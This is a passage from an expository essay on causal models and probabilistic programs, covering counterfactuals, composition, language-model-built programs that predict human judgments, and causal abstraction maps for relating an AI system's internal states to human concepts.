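Counterfactuals about numbers require some care with the random choices. Ibeling (2018), in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models*, treats all the chance in a program as one endless list of coin flips. Once we fix the list, every counterfactual is either true or false, and its probability is the share of lists that make it true. But suppose students sometimes do bring pencils, and the program flips coins for each student before it draws the number of spare pencils in the cupboard. With 15 students instead of 10, the program uses more flips on students, so it draws the number of spare pencils from later flips. That number could then change merely because of the order of the code.

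Icard suggests writing programs so that no coin flip directly affects two variables. One way is to give each named choice its own coin flips, much as Church keeps one strength for each name.

Some links in these programs also aren't causal. The number of students determines whether there is a twelfth student, but it doesn't cause that student to forget a pencil. Icard accepts this because people understand "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue" as easily as "if the vase had dropped, it would have broken". This is reasonable for a theory of how people think and talk, but less helpful to someone who wants to know which variables they could change by acting on the world.

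### Two neighbours who both turn up

So far, Icard's definition has given the answers we would expect from an SCM. His example of two neighbours shows that it doesn't always. Bea and Cam would each like to help Alf if he is in trouble, but not if the other is already helping. When they hear that he is in trouble, each looks to see whether the other is on the way. Neither is, so both get ready and go, without looking again:

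```
if Alf is in trouble and Cam is not going:  Bea intends to go
if Alf is in trouble and Bea is not going:  Cam intends to go
Bea is going  =  Bea intends to go
Cam is going  =  Cam intends to go
```

At the start, nobody is in trouble and nobody is going anywhere. If we intervene to put Alf in trouble, both neighbours go. If we put Alf in trouble and also set "Bea is going" to true from the start, Cam sees Bea on the way and stays at home.

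No SCM can give this pair of answers, because every SCM satisfies a rule called composition. If setting A would make both B and C true, then setting both A and B would also make C true. To see why, suppose that B and C are both true when we set A and solve the equations. If we then replace the equation for B with "B = true", the old solution still satisfies every equation, because B was already true in it. An SCM has only one solution, so C must still be true.

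The following two equations for the neighbours don't form an SCM: Bea goes if Alf is in trouble and Cam doesn't go, and Cam goes if Alf is in trouble and Bea doesn't. When Alf is in trouble, the equations have two solutions rather than one. Only one neighbour helps in each solution, so the equations also don't allow both to turn up.

The program violates composition because it uses one variable for two moments. The difficulty disappears if "Bea is going at first" and "Bea is going later" are separate variables, and likewise for Cam. Each neighbour's later action then depends on what the other is doing at first. Putting Alf in trouble makes both go later but leaves both at home at first. If we also set "Bea is going later" to true, Cam still goes, as composition requires. If we instead set "Bea is going at first" to true, Cam stays at home. This doesn't violate composition, because Bea was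 not going at first when we only put Alf in trouble.

Ibeling and Icard (2018), in *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models*, agree that including time removes the problem, but they think requiring it everywhere is too strict because we often don't know the order of a program's internal steps. An image generator asked for a city might produce a blue sky with clouds, yet produce no clouds when asked for a city with a blue sky. This fairly describes how such systems respond to requests, but in the neighbours example, anyone who wants to act needs to know whether to send Bea before or after Cam looks.

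Probabilistic logic programming handles circular cases differently. Its programs consist of if-then rules and some probabilities. An intervention that makes a statement true deletes every rule that concludes the statement and adds the statement as a fact. In *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026) apply this approach to Anna and Kilian, who are drinking tea when the doorbell rings. Each will answer the door if the other doesn't. Under their method, which treats everything as happening at once, exactly one of them answers, and each is equally likely to be the one who does. An older method that plays events out in time gives no result, because the rules do not determine who moves first.

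If a model leaves out time, effects can accidentally influence their causes. In another version, two children, Martina and Lukas, are at the door on Halloween. Anna has a two-thirds chance of hearing the bell, and Kilian has a three-quarters chance. If Anna answers, the children get a chocolate bar, and one of them eats it. If Kilian answers, they get nothing.

When both adults hear the bell, the rules allow three outcomes: Kilian answers, Anna answers and Martina eats the chocolate, or Anna answers and Lukas eats it. A standard method assigns these equal probability, so Anna answers two times out of three. If Martina decides not to eat any chocolate, only two outcomes remain, and Anna answers half the time. Including the times when only one adult hears the bell, Martina's decision lowers Anna's chance of answering from 50 to 42 percent, even though a child would eat the chocolate only after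 Anna answers.

Rückschloß and Weitkämper avoid this by working out who answers before who eats. They group statements that depend on one another in a cycle, then arrange the groups in an ordinary Bayes net. Anna's chance is then 42 percent whatever Martina decides. The method doesn't need clock time, but it does need an order of causes. For ProbLog programs, where the randomness is in the external facts, the standard method goes wrong only if some cycle of rules passes through a "not", as when each person answers if the other does not.

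### When a program and a graph are the same model

Very few laws about interventions hold for programs in general. Ibeling and Icard's 2018 paper describes how a program can detect an intervention by trying to change a variable and checking whether the change took effect. Such a program can behave one way normally and in an unrelated way under each intervention. We can then infer almost nothing about its behavior under one intervention from its behavior under another.

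Ibeling and Icard (2019), in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*, identify a class of better-behaved programs and prove that they match a class of SCMs. These SCMs have an infinite list of variables. Each variable has a whole-number time, and its equation uses only variables with earlier times. One algorithm must calculate every equation, and another must give every variable's time. Each of these SCMs has a matching program in the class, which gives every variable the same value under every intervention that an algorithm can specify, and each program in the class has a matching SCM.

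The programs must meet four conditions, one of which is that they write each variable at most once. Suppose a program turns a lamp on, takes a photograph and turns the lamp off. It ends with the lamp off and a bright photograph. If we hold the lamp at "off", its final value, the photograph is dark. No equation for the photograph in terms of the lamp's final value can give both results. The race program also breaks this condition, since it first leaves the hare in place and then sometimes moves it, but it can be fixed by drawing the jump before writing the hare's position.

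An SCM has a value for every variable under every intervention, so the program must also give every variable a value eventually, whatever the intervention. It may run forever, as long as it reaches each variable at some point. Suppose the race program has a variable for the step at which the hare catches up, and we hold the hare at 0 throughout. The program keeps assigning values to the tortoise's positions, but it never assigns one to the catching-up step. It can't write "never" there either, because the positions so far don't rule out the hare catching up later.

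This is why a question is harder to answer without a deadline. We can use a 40-step graph to find out whether the hare catches up by step 40. To find out whether it ever catches up, we would need a variable that depends on infinitely many positions, and no algorithm can read them all. In Icard's race, the hare's average speed equals the tortoise's, and the hare eventually catches up with probability 1. Icard points out that if the tortoise were even slightly faster, there would be some chance that the hare never caught up.

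Ibeling and Icard call a program "functional" if holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. This requires programs to obey the composition rule. Suppose a tug-of-war program makes Bob's team lose whenever it detects that someone is controlling his effort. If Bob is trying anyway, forcing him to try doesn't change his effort, but his team now loses. This can't happen in an SCM, where the winner can depend on the value of Bob's effort but not on how that value was set.

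Finally, an algorithm must be able to assign each variable a time so that it affects only variables with later times. Ibeling and Icard call such programs "monotone". Suppose Bea decides first on weekdays and Cam decides first at weekends, and whoever decides second stays at home if the other is going. Bea's decision affects Cam's on weekdays, and Cam's affects Bea's at weekends, so neither decision can have the earlier time on every day. We can repair the program by using variables for the first and second decisions instead of Bea's and Cam's.

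The need for a time order also excludes causes that go back forever, such as the chain of ancestors in Goodman and colleagues' program for eye colour. If every ancestor's eye colour is a variable, each must have an earlier time than the next generation's, but whole numbers can't decrease forever. The program also never finishes if we intervene so that everyone copies a parent, because it keeps looking further back for a colour. Cutting off each chain after 100 people would solve both problems and affect only about one run in 38,000.

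No algorithm can check whether an arbitrary program meets these conditions. For example, confirming that every variable gets a value would require solving the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops.

The proof of the theorem is direct. To turn an SCM into a program, we have the computer calculate each variable from its equation, first calculating any earlier variables that it needs. To turn a program into an SCM, we need an equation for each variable X. We get X's value for any given values of the other variables by running the program with those variables held at those values and seeing what it writes for X, so we can use this procedure as the equation.

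*Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) extends the theorem to programs with random choices. The program and the SCM both use an infinite list of fair coin flips, and they give the same probabilities under every intervention that an algorithm can specify. They also match for each fixed list of flips, so they give the same counterfactuals.

Programs that meet the conditions differ from a fixed-variable graph in that the graph has finitely many variables. Whether we write the model as code or equations doesn't matter. If a question involves only finitely many variables, such as who wins one tug-of-war match, we can truncate the list of variables and get an ordinary graph that gives the same answers.

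By the theorem, if a program of this kind perfectly predicts someone's judgments in an experiment, an infinite SCM predicts them equally well, so the judgments alone can't show which of the two the person uses. But nobody could store an infinite list of equations. A person could have such an SCM in mind only as a finite rule for producing the equations, and that rule would itself be a program.

### The seventy-seventh aircraft

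An infinite list of variables has to cover objects that may not exist. In Ibeling and Icard's example, the variable for the position of the 77th aircraft has the special value "undefined" if there are fewer than 77. An SCM can represent BLOG's radar model this way, with position variables for every possible aircraft, nearly all of which are undefined in a typical situation.

Intervening on the number of aircraft means replacing its equation with a fixed value. Suppose there are five aircraft, and we ask whether two would have been dangerously close if there had been ten. We replace the equation with "number = 10". The positions of aircraft 6 to 10 then change from "undefined" to actual places, using random choices that were already in the model but had no effect. The first five aircraft stay where they were, unless the model has them avoid the others.

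Nothing about an aircraft determines its number. If the model treats all aircraft alike, the 120 ways of numbering five aircraft are equally probable given what the radar screen shows. Intervening on the position of aircraft 3 therefore moves one of the five at random, and reducing the number of aircraft from five to four removes whichever one happens to be number 5. That may be a fair reading of "if there had been one aircraft fewer", but not of "if that aircraft had stayed on the ground", which refers to a particular aircraft.

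An air traffic controller who talks about "that aircraft" means the one that produced a particular blip. The program records where each blip came from, so it can find the right aircraft in each possible situation. But the aircraft may be number 2 in one situation and number 5 in another, so an intervention on it has no single variable to change. We have to specify the target as "whichever aircraft produced this blip" and have the program look up its number each time. Icard's definition fixes a list of variables in advance, so it does not cover this case as it stands, though we could add a line of code to do the lookup.

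Some interventions on such a model make no sense. For example, we could set the number of aircraft to 3 and the position of the 77th to a point above Paris, though there would be no 77th aircraft. Halpern and Peters (2021), in *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, handle such cases by giving each model a list of allowed interventions, meant to be the feasible or meaningful ones. Their formal language can't express claims about any other intervention.

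Halpern and Peters are mainly interested in continuous time. The temperature of a room has a value at every instant, which requires infinitely many variables with infinitely many possible values. We also can't calculate the temperature at one instant from the temperature at the previous instant, because no instant comes immediately before another. Their models therefore list the possible outcomes directly for each allowed intervention and each setting of the outside variables, instead of using equations.

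Without equations, nothing automatically connects the outcomes of different interventions, so some laws that hold for SCMs can fail. Halpern and Peters work out which properties particular laws restore. If a model is finite and allows every intervention, adding all the usual laws makes it equivalent to an ordinary SCM. But if only some interventions are allowed, even a finite model can obey all of these laws and still match no SCM.

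We may not need continuous time to model people. The intuitive physics engine moves objects in short steps, and its errors are small compared with the viewer's uncertainty about where things are. The time steps in Ibeling and Icard's SCMs are enough for that. The list of allowed interventions is useful even with discrete steps, because an open-universe model has many variables that nobody could sensibly set.

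### Finding the arrows in a program

The arrows in a causal graph show which variables directly cause which others, but in a program we have to work this out. Icard defines X as a direct cause of Y if changing X while holding every other variable fixed can change the value of Y. In a program with random choices, X only has to change the probability of some value of Y.

An algorithm can look for an arrow from X to Y by trying pairs of interventions one after another. The search will eventually find a pair that gives different values of Y if the arrow exists, but it may go on forever if the arrow doesn't. Icard proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether an arrow exists. Given any program, we could write another that runs it on X and stores the result in Y. The new program has an arrow from X to Y unless the original gives the same result for every input, and no algorithm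 can determine that for every program.

This can be hard even in a single case. For example, a program might read four whole numbers *x*, *y*, *z* and *n* from X, and write 1 in Y if *x*, *y* and *z* are positive, *n* is greater than 2 and *xⁿ* + *yⁿ* = *zⁿ*, and 0 otherwise. There is an arrow from X to Y only if Fermat's Last Theorem is false, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it true.

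We could put the same test into an equation in an SCM with two variables, and it would be just as hard to tell whether there should be an arrow between them. The problem comes from the unlimited number of values that X can take, not from the use of code. If there are finitely many variables and each has finitely many values, a computer can try every combination. For larger models, we can draw a cautious graph, with an arrow from X to Y whenever the lines that calculate Y read X. This graph will include every arrow that makes a difference, and possibly some that don't.

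Given a set of claims about what would happen under various interventions, we can ask whether any model could make them all true. Ibeling and Icard prove that this problem is NP-complete with an infinite list, just as it is with a finite one. An algorithm can always solve it, though it may take a long time.

### One rule, many arrows

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth describes programs as causal models with repeated structure. The graph of the race, for example, has an endless chain of arrows from each position of the hare to the next, all produced by the same few lines of code. If a function calls itself, as the one for eye colour does, its graph repeats the same pattern for each call.

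Reusing a rule saves space and can also help us find out which way causes run. For logic programs without circular rules, intervening on the program gives the same probabilities as intervening on the Bayes net it generates. But when a computer learns such a program from observations, the direction of the arrows may be a guess, because several graphs can fit the same probabilities. Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming*, show that reused rules can determine the direction.

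In one example, the only rule is that an intelligent student who takes a course has a certain chance of passing it. Moe takes English and maths, and Ana takes English and sport. Applied to these students, the rule produces four arrows, each from a student's intelligence to one of that student's results.

If we had only the data, we would find that Moe's English and maths results are related, but not once we know how intelligent Moe is. Three graphs would explain this. Intelligence might affect both results, passing English might make Moe intelligent, which then helps in maths, or passing maths might make Moe intelligent, which then helps in English.

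If we assume that all arrows between intelligence and results point the same way, we can rule out the two graphs in which one result affects intelligence and intelligence affects the other. If both results affected intelligence, they would be unrelated to each other, which contradicts the data, so intelligence must affect both results. We can then apply the same direction to a student who takes just one course, where the data alone could not determine the direction.

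People might learn causal directions in a similar way. Once a spectator has worked out that effort affects who wins a tug-of-war match, and not the other way round, they don't have to work it out again for the next match.

The assumption does not always hold. In an example from Wurm and colleagues, immunity prevents illness, but illness later leads to immunity, so the arrows between the two run in both directions. In such cases, they recommend using the order of the time steps to decide which way each arrow points.

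## Do people have one standing model, or build a new one for each question?

Each program so far is hand-coded and covers only the influences its programmer chose in advance. The tug-of-war program, for example, covers strength and laziness. But if a spectator hears that a player, Kay, hurt a shoulder in the first match, they will expect less of Kay in the second. The spectator may have had a model all along in which shoulder injuries matter, or may have built one on hearing the news.

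### Two ways to leave a model open

The models of urns and aircraft leave open how many objects there are, and the tug-of-war program accepts any player's name, but the programmer had to anticipate each kind of object. If we enter that a player has a hurt shoulder, the tug-of-war program returns an error, because none of its definitions cover injuries.

A model can also leave open which considerations matter, while a hand-written program does not. A programmer could add a catch-all term for "anything else that affects a player". This would make unexpected results less surprising, but it would not imply that an energy drink helps a player and a stomach virus hurts one.

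A modeler could instead try to include everything a person knows. Tenenbaum (2026) doubts that people have such a "giant monolithic probabilistic codebase". One problem is the amount of computation it would need. Church draws a value only when a run needs it, so knowing about whales would not slow down a question about tug-of-war. But if the definition of a player's pull included sleep, illness, shoes, weather and every other possible influence, each run would need a value for all of them, for every player. Most of these values would be wasted, because nobody has mentioned influences such as the players' shoes.

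Tenenbaum and his colleagues propose that people build a small program for the situation they face, using fragments of models they remember from similar situations. The program would include only what seems relevant, so a person could reason with it quickly. The next situation might require a different program.

### From a paragraph to a program

To test this idea, researchers needed a system that writes its own programs. Language models, which learn from text and computer code, made that practical. In an early example that Tenenbaum describes, a language model translated descriptions such as "a tall stack of red blocks" into code for a physics simulation, though the researchers supplied the physics themselves. The simulation predicted which colour people would expect to fall off a bumped table almost as well as it did when people saw pictures instead.

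Wong and colleagues have a language model write the whole program, in a system they call a Model Synthesis Architecture. The language model is Llama 3.1 70B, and the programs are in WebPPL, a probabilistic programming language similar to Church. In one of their examples, Kay beats Avery in the first match but pulls a shoulder muscle, which limits Kay's pulling from then on. The system works in five stages:

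1. **Parsing.** The language model translates each sentence and question into a line of code, such as "condition: pulled_muscle(Kay, match 1)". At this stage, "pulled_muscle" is only a name, with no definition.
2. **Background knowledge.** The language model describes in ordinary English what matters and how. Here it adds that such injuries are rare and weaken a player in later matches, and that stronger players probably try harder.
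3. **Dependency graph.** It also lists which quantities depend on which. For example, a player's pull depends on strength, effort and earlier injuries. The system produces eight descriptions, each with its own graph, and the language model scores them to choose the best.
4. **Program.** The language model turns the chosen description and graph into a WebPPL program that defines all the names from the first stage. The system accepts a program if it runs and gives answers.
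5. **Inference.** The computer runs the program and answers the questions by rejection sampling.

Wong and colleagues included the graph because the programs then followed the descriptions more accurately. They expect better language models to need it less.

In plainer notation, the central part of the program for Kay comes to this:

```
strength(player)             = remember: draw at random
effort(player, match)        = remember: draw at random,
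                                 usually higher for stronger players
pulled_muscle(player, match) = remember: true with chance 0.05
pull(player, match)          = strength(player) × effort(player, match)
                                 × 0.7 if the player is already injured
```

The injury should affect our estimate of Kay's strength as well as our predictions. Suppose strengths average 10 with a standard deviation of 3, as before, and everyone tries their hardest. If Kay loses the second match to an unknown opponent, our estimate would normally fall to about 8.3. But if Kay was pulling at 70 percent, it falls only to about 9.4, because the injury helps to explain the loss.

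The remark is informative because Kay is injured in the first match in only one run in twenty. This also makes the program slow to use, since the computer has to throw away the other nineteen runs whatever the results of the matches.

### Strangers add their own remarks

Wong and colleagues compared the system with people in three experiments, using short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story gave the results of several matches. Some included an upset, such as a single loss by someone who otherwise kept winning.

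| Experiment | What people read besides the results | People | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A full explanation of what decides a match | 78 | 18 |
| 2 | A brief description that left out most of the details | 80 | 18 |
| 3 | A brief description and a remark by another participant | 20 | 9 |

Each story came with eight questions: three about how strong particular athletes were, three about their effort or shooting accuracy in one match, and two about who would win a new match. People answered each question by clicking five times on a scale to show how uncertain they were. For each story, the system simulated ten participants, using a separately written program for each.

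For the third experiment, 20 other people acted as sports commentators. They wrote remarks that would change their own prediction about a match, for example that a player had just drunk an energy drink. The researchers had not planned for these remarks, so their hand-written programs could not handle them.

Wong and colleagues measured the fit in two ways. R², the square of the correlation, shows how well the system's average answers track people's. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the system's answers would have to move along the scale to match the whole spread of people's answers. On both measures, the system was generally about as close to people as one half of the participants was to the other half.

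They also had Llama answer the questions without writing a program, either directly or after reasoning step by step in words. In tug-of-war, these answers matched people's almost as well as the programs' did. The gap was wider in canoe racing, although the causes were nearly the same. This may be because psychologists have published many tug-of-war problems, which Llama may have seen in training, while the canoe races were new. In biathlon, the programs and the direct answers matched people's answers about equally well. The programs' advantage was largest in the third experiment, where the remarks introduced new considerations.

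Llama's own answers often gave too much weight to upsets. In one canoe story, athlete A kept beating athlete C but lost once. People thought C was weaker than average. Llama, with or without step-by-step reasoning, rated C as particularly strong and expected C's team to beat A's next time. A program has to weigh A's one loss against all the earlier wins, and can attribute the loss to a lack of effort that day.

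The programs did not reproduce the way people's clicks clustered around a few values, though. The programs' answers were spread more smoothly over the scale. Llama's answers also clustered, but often around the wrong values.

### How much the experiments show

The first two experiments show that a computer can write programs that predict people's judgments about as well as hand-written ones do. These experiments give little reason to think that people build models on demand, because a standing model of strength and effort would also explain the answers. Only the third experiment directly tests whether people build models on demand, and it was small. The researchers chose nine remarks, each about a single athlete, from a set of 81, and left out general ones such as "it was raining".

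A simpler model might have handled those nine remarks without anyone having to build a new model for each story. A hand-written program could include one extra variable for each athlete, a boost or handicap, and a language model could set its size after reading the remark. An energy drink might add 30 percent, and a bad night's sleep might subtract 20. Wong and colleagues did not test such a program, which would be harder to beat than Llama's direct answers. Remarks that change how the causes fit together, such as "Kay only tries when Avery is watching", would better test whether people build new models.

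The comparison with Llama was also uneven. When Llama wrote programs, its instructions included worked examples from the other sports, with complete programs, but when it answered directly, it received only the instructions that people had seen. Some of the programs' advantage may therefore come from the examples, which already combined a lasting strength with something that varies from match to match.

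The examples heavily influenced the programs. The system could rearrange concepts from the examples but struggled to invent new ones, most obviously concepts of time. Its programs often failed to restrict an injury to later matches until Wong and colleagues supplied functions for "before" and "after". This error changes the estimates of strength. If everyone again tries their hardest, Kay's win over Avery should raise the estimate of Kay's strength to about 11.7. A program that wrongly weakens Kay in that match too raises the estimate to about 12.4, because winning while injured takes more strength.

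The programs also varied too little. People's answers about canoe racing differed noticeably between the full and the brief descriptions, which suggests they filled in the missing details in their own ways. The system's answers hardly changed, and its average answers about athletes' strength in the two experiments correlated with an R² of at least 0.99 in every sport.

Finally, people saw all eight questions about a story together and had to think about the story for 15 seconds before answering, so they may have built one model and used it for all eight. The experiments therefore can't show whether people build a new model for each question or only for each situation. Researchers could test this by asking different groups about the same match for different purposes, such as betting on it or preventing injuries, and checking whether the groups consider different factors.

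### Deciding what to include

A person who builds a small model has to leave most things out, which raises the question of how they choose what to include. Bass and colleagues left the same question open when they proposed that people make errors in physical reasoning because they simulate only part of a scene. Choosing the best small model in advance seems to defeat the purpose of using one, because to be sure that leaving out an object makes no difference, a person would have to run the simulation with everything in it and compare the results.

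*"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people add objects to a mental model as they go. To predict where a ball will land after falling through obstacles, the paper's model starts with only the ball and the floor. It moves the imagined ball one step, checks the scene for objects near the ball's path, and adds them. It may later drop obstacles that no longer matter. This process doesn't require comparing complete models.

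They tested this on data from earlier experiments in which people planned a route through a maze. In two of the experiments, the walls were hidden until people moved the mouse over them, so the researchers could see which walls each person checked. The model's predictions correlated at 0.88 and 0.95 with how often people uncovered each wall. The correlations were 0.65 and 0.74 for a rival model, which picks the walls most useful for planning and as few of them as possible. In a third experiment, which tested people's memory of the walls, the two models did almost equally well.

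This is good evidence that people don't settle on a list of relevant objects before they start to think. But the method depends on objects in these tasks affecting each other only when they are close, and on people being able to look at the scene whenever they like. Someone who hears about Kay's shoulder has no scene to scan and must search their memory instead. Chen and colleagues' model also adds only walls and obstacles, whose effects it already covers. It explains how people might choose among known kinds of object, but not how they come to consider an injury.

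### Would a stronger language model need the programs?

Language models have improved since Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, but they have not matched people's answers when responding directly, without writing a program. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 language models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on 258 experiments on everyday reasoning. The models answered directly, as participants would. On experiments presented in text, the best model's average answers had an R² of 0.59 with people's, compared with 0.93 between two halves of the human participants. On videos, the best R² was 0.43.

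Unreliable data do not seem to explain the gap. When Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new people, the new answers had an average R² of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, a recent Google model.

So replacing Llama with a newer model probably would not be enough to match people on every kind of everyday reasoning. But *CogGym* does not show that writing programs would match people better, because none of the models wrote programs. Its averages also cover subjects as different as moral judgment and physics, and the fit varied widely even between experiments from the same paper. The relevant comparison is between a current model's direct answers and its programs, on the same stories and with the same examples. Wong and colleagues expect the strongest models to do better at both.

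The most capable language model may not be the best stand-in for a person. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses, each as a sentence and a short Python program. The system does not use models trained to reason at length, because that training rewards a single best answer, while weighing evidence requires many plausible hypotheses.

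### Reasoning without a model

Some researchers doubt that people use a structured model for most everyday questions. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people to complete short stories by choosing the likelier of two endings. In one story, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the coffee gets either warmer or colder. The stove can't heat something on the table, and 79 percent of people correctly chose "colder", but fewer than 1 percent did when the story was about stew instead of coffee.

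A model of stoves and tables should give the same answer for both. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people respond to the whole familiar pattern of stew and a stove together, instead of working out the effect from general rules. People in a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so carelessness doesn't fully explain the mistakes. Language models made similar mistakes, though the most accurate ones, including GPT-5.2, outperformed people and resembled them less.

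Studdiford and Lupyan then looked inside a smaller language model, Gemma 4 12B, whose errors were the most like people's. Some of its components responded mainly to particular things, such as a painting or a mountain, and others to relations such as "north of". Switching off the first group made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the second had less effect than switching off components at random. This is good evidence about why Gemma's answers resemble people's, but people could make the same errors for another reason.

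They may make the mistake while building the model. Someone who reads about stew and a stove may imagine the stew on the stove, and then reason correctly about the wrong scene. The Model Synthesis Architecture allows for this because its first four stages rely on a language model, which is a kind of pattern matcher. The two accounts differ only about what happens next, so we could test them with follow-up questions. If people have imagined the stew on the stove, they should also expect the pot to be too hot to touch and the table to stay cool. If they are only completing a familiar pattern, their answers need not be consistent.

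Another rival is Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. In one experiment, people choose between two options, each of which usually leads to a different second choice. Some people plan ahead, and others repeat what worked last time. Centaur reproduces this mixture, yet *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that it has no explicit representation of which option leads where. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) therefore calls it a model of behaviour without cognition. That may not matter to someone who only wants to predict choices, but Centaur could not easily serve as a target model, because it doesn't come with a list of variables, such as strength or effort, that another system's states could correspond to.

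### What stays the same between questions

If people do build models on demand, no single graph or program is *the* human model of tug-of-war. Each model they build may be quite small. Suppose four players compete in three matches, changing partners each time. The graph needs 25 variables: four strengths, twelve efforts, six team pulls and three winners. A remark about a pulled muscle adds a yes-or-no variable for each player in each match, which makes 37. The story names all the players, so the list of variables is complete before inference begins, and one could draw the graph on a sheet of paper. (This would not work for the dogs behind the fence, where the number of objects is part of the question.)

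A fixed-variable graph could therefore be a good description of the model that someone uses on a particular occasion, even if they need something more like a program to produce it. What lasts from one occasion to the next is the stock of concepts, such as strength, effort and injury, and the procedure that selects and combines them. To map an AI system's model onto a human one, we might then identify the states that correspond to each concept once, and reuse that work whenever a new graph needs the concept. (The next section considers whether a separate map for each situation could work.)

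This works only if a concept means the same thing each time. In the current system it may not, because the language model writes a new definition of effort for every program, and effort may depend on strength in one program but not in another. The knowledge that persists between programs is in Llama's billions of numerical settings, which are no easier to read than those of the AI system we wanted to translate. Wong and colleagues suggest that future versions could save useful concepts and build on them. A library of saved concepts would be a much better target for translation than the present system, because people could inspect and correct it.

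The procedure for choosing concepts matters as much as the concepts themselves. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that builds a model of someone's mind to answer questions about what they believe or want, and reports that the system sometimes leaves out a relevant mental variable. The model can still produce an answer, and nothing in it shows what is missing. Similarly, a model built to predict who will win a match may have no variable for whether anyone is in pain.

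## Can an abstraction map have a program as its target?

People may build a small graph for each occasion from a lasting stock of concepts. A translation of an AI system's states into human terms could therefore target either the graph or the program that produces it. Either way, causal abstraction requires interventions to give matching results in the AI's model and the human one. The standard definitions best suit graphs with a fixed list of variables. They also allow some programs as targets, but they have problems when a system tracks several objects of the same kind.

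### Two routes to the same answer

In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) describe 99 people voting for or against a proposal. The campaign can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. A detailed model has a variable for each vote, one for each advertisement and one for the total. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the advertisements affect everyone in a group in the same way. A coarse model can therefore replace the 99 votes with three group totals, and the overall total with which side won.

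Two maps connect the models. The abstraction map, usually written τ (tau), turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, here by adding up the votes in each group. A second map, ω (omega), matches interventions. Running the first advertisement in the detailed model, for example, corresponds to running it in the coarse one. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, put the central requirement in one equation, which in plainer notation comes to this:

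```
τ( result of L under i )  =  result of H under ω(i)
```

L is the detailed ("low-level") model, H is the coarse ("high-level") model, and i is an intervention. On the left, we run the advertisement, let all 99 people vote and add up the votes. On the right, we run the advertisement in the coarse model and calculate the group totals directly. Both sides must give the same totals, or the same probabilities if the models involve chance.

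Some interventions on the detailed model have no counterpart in the coarse model. If we make one person vote yes, the group's total can still be anything from 1 to 33, and no intervention on the coarse model limits the total to that range. Setting all 33 votes in the group does have a counterpart, because it sets the total.

An earlier definition, by Rubenstein and colleagues in 2017, let modellers choose τ and ω separately. Beckers and Halpern show that this is too permissive. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in one model, and the two are causally unrelated in another. We could match "set the switch" in the first model with "set the switch and the lamp to the same position" in the second. The models would then give the same results for every intervention on the list, even though the switch controls the lamp in only one of them.

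Beckers and Halpern therefore derive ω from τ. To find the counterpart of a detailed intervention, we apply τ to every detailed state consistent with it. If the results are exactly the coarse states consistent with some coarse intervention, the two interventions match. Otherwise the detailed intervention has no counterpart. Beckers and Halpern also require every coarse state to correspond to at least one detailed state, and every setting of the detailed model's outside variables to correspond to a setting of the coarse model's. We need this last condition for counterfactuals, which concern one particular case, so it isn't enough for the models to agree on average.

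The strictest version, which Beckers and Halpern expect to be the most useful in practice, is constructive abstraction. Each coarse variable has a fixed cluster of detailed variables that overlaps with no other cluster, and τ calculates the coarse variable from that cluster alone. Every intervention on the coarse model must also have a counterpart in the detailed model. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show in *Causal Abstraction* (2023) that any such map amounts to three steps: ignore some variables, merge the others into clusters, and merge values of a cluster that we don't need to tell apart. For example, the 33 votes in a group can turn out in about 8.6 billion ways, which the third step merges into 34 totals.

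Merging values is safe only if they have the same effects. Suppose one voter were a newspaper editor whose vote influenced people in another group. Two voting patterns with the same group total could then lead to different results, so the total would no longer be a usable variable.

### Two aircraft in two slots

Suppose an AI system tracks two aircraft, P and Q, as they approach an airport. It stores their distances from the runway in two memory slots, A and B. Slot A holds the distance of whichever aircraft the system detected first, and a third value, the tag, records which aircraft that was. An air traffic controller's model has one variable for P's distance and another for Q's. P is 20 km away and Q is 35 km away.

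| Detected first | Slot A | Slot B | Effect of writing 50 in slot A |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 20 | 35 | P moves from 20 to 50 km |
| Q | 35 | 20 | Q moves from 35 to 50 km |

The same change to the AI system moves a different aircraft in each row, so neither slot A nor slot B can be the cluster for P's distance. The two slots and the tag together always determine P's distance, but clusters can't overlap, so using all three for P leaves nothing for Q. Merging everything into a single variable for the pair of distances is also possible, but then we couldn't move one aircraft without specifying where the other is. No constructive abstraction has separate variables for P and Q, even though the system contains complete information about both.

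Overlap is also a problem in simple physics. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the detailed model has an object's speed, height and mass, and the coarse model has its kinetic and potential energy. Both energies depend on the mass, so changing the mass alone changes both. Beckers and Halpern make the abstraction work by allowing only interventions that set speed, height and mass together.

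The difficulty in the aircraft case is binding, the link inside a model between an object and the place where it is stored. The controller's variables belong to particular aircraft, while the system's belong to places in memory, and which aircraft is stored in which place changes from run to run.

Quantities that do not depend on which aircraft is which avoid the problem. In both rows of the table, one aircraft is within 30 km of the runway and the two are 15 km apart. Such quantities are symmetric, meaning they stay the same when we swap the contents of the slots. The cluster for the number of aircraft within 30 km consists of the two slots, in either order. Setting that number to zero corresponds to moving both aircraft further out. As with the group totals, this works only if nothing else in the controller's model depends on exactly where the aircraft are.

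A binding problem is easy to overlook when one order is much more common than the other. Researchers often measure a map's fit by the share of interventions for which the two models give the same answer. If the system detects P first in 95 percent of test runs, the rule "slot A is P" will score at least 95 percent, even though it will move the wrong aircraft whenever Q comes first.

### Capping the list, or keeping only summaries

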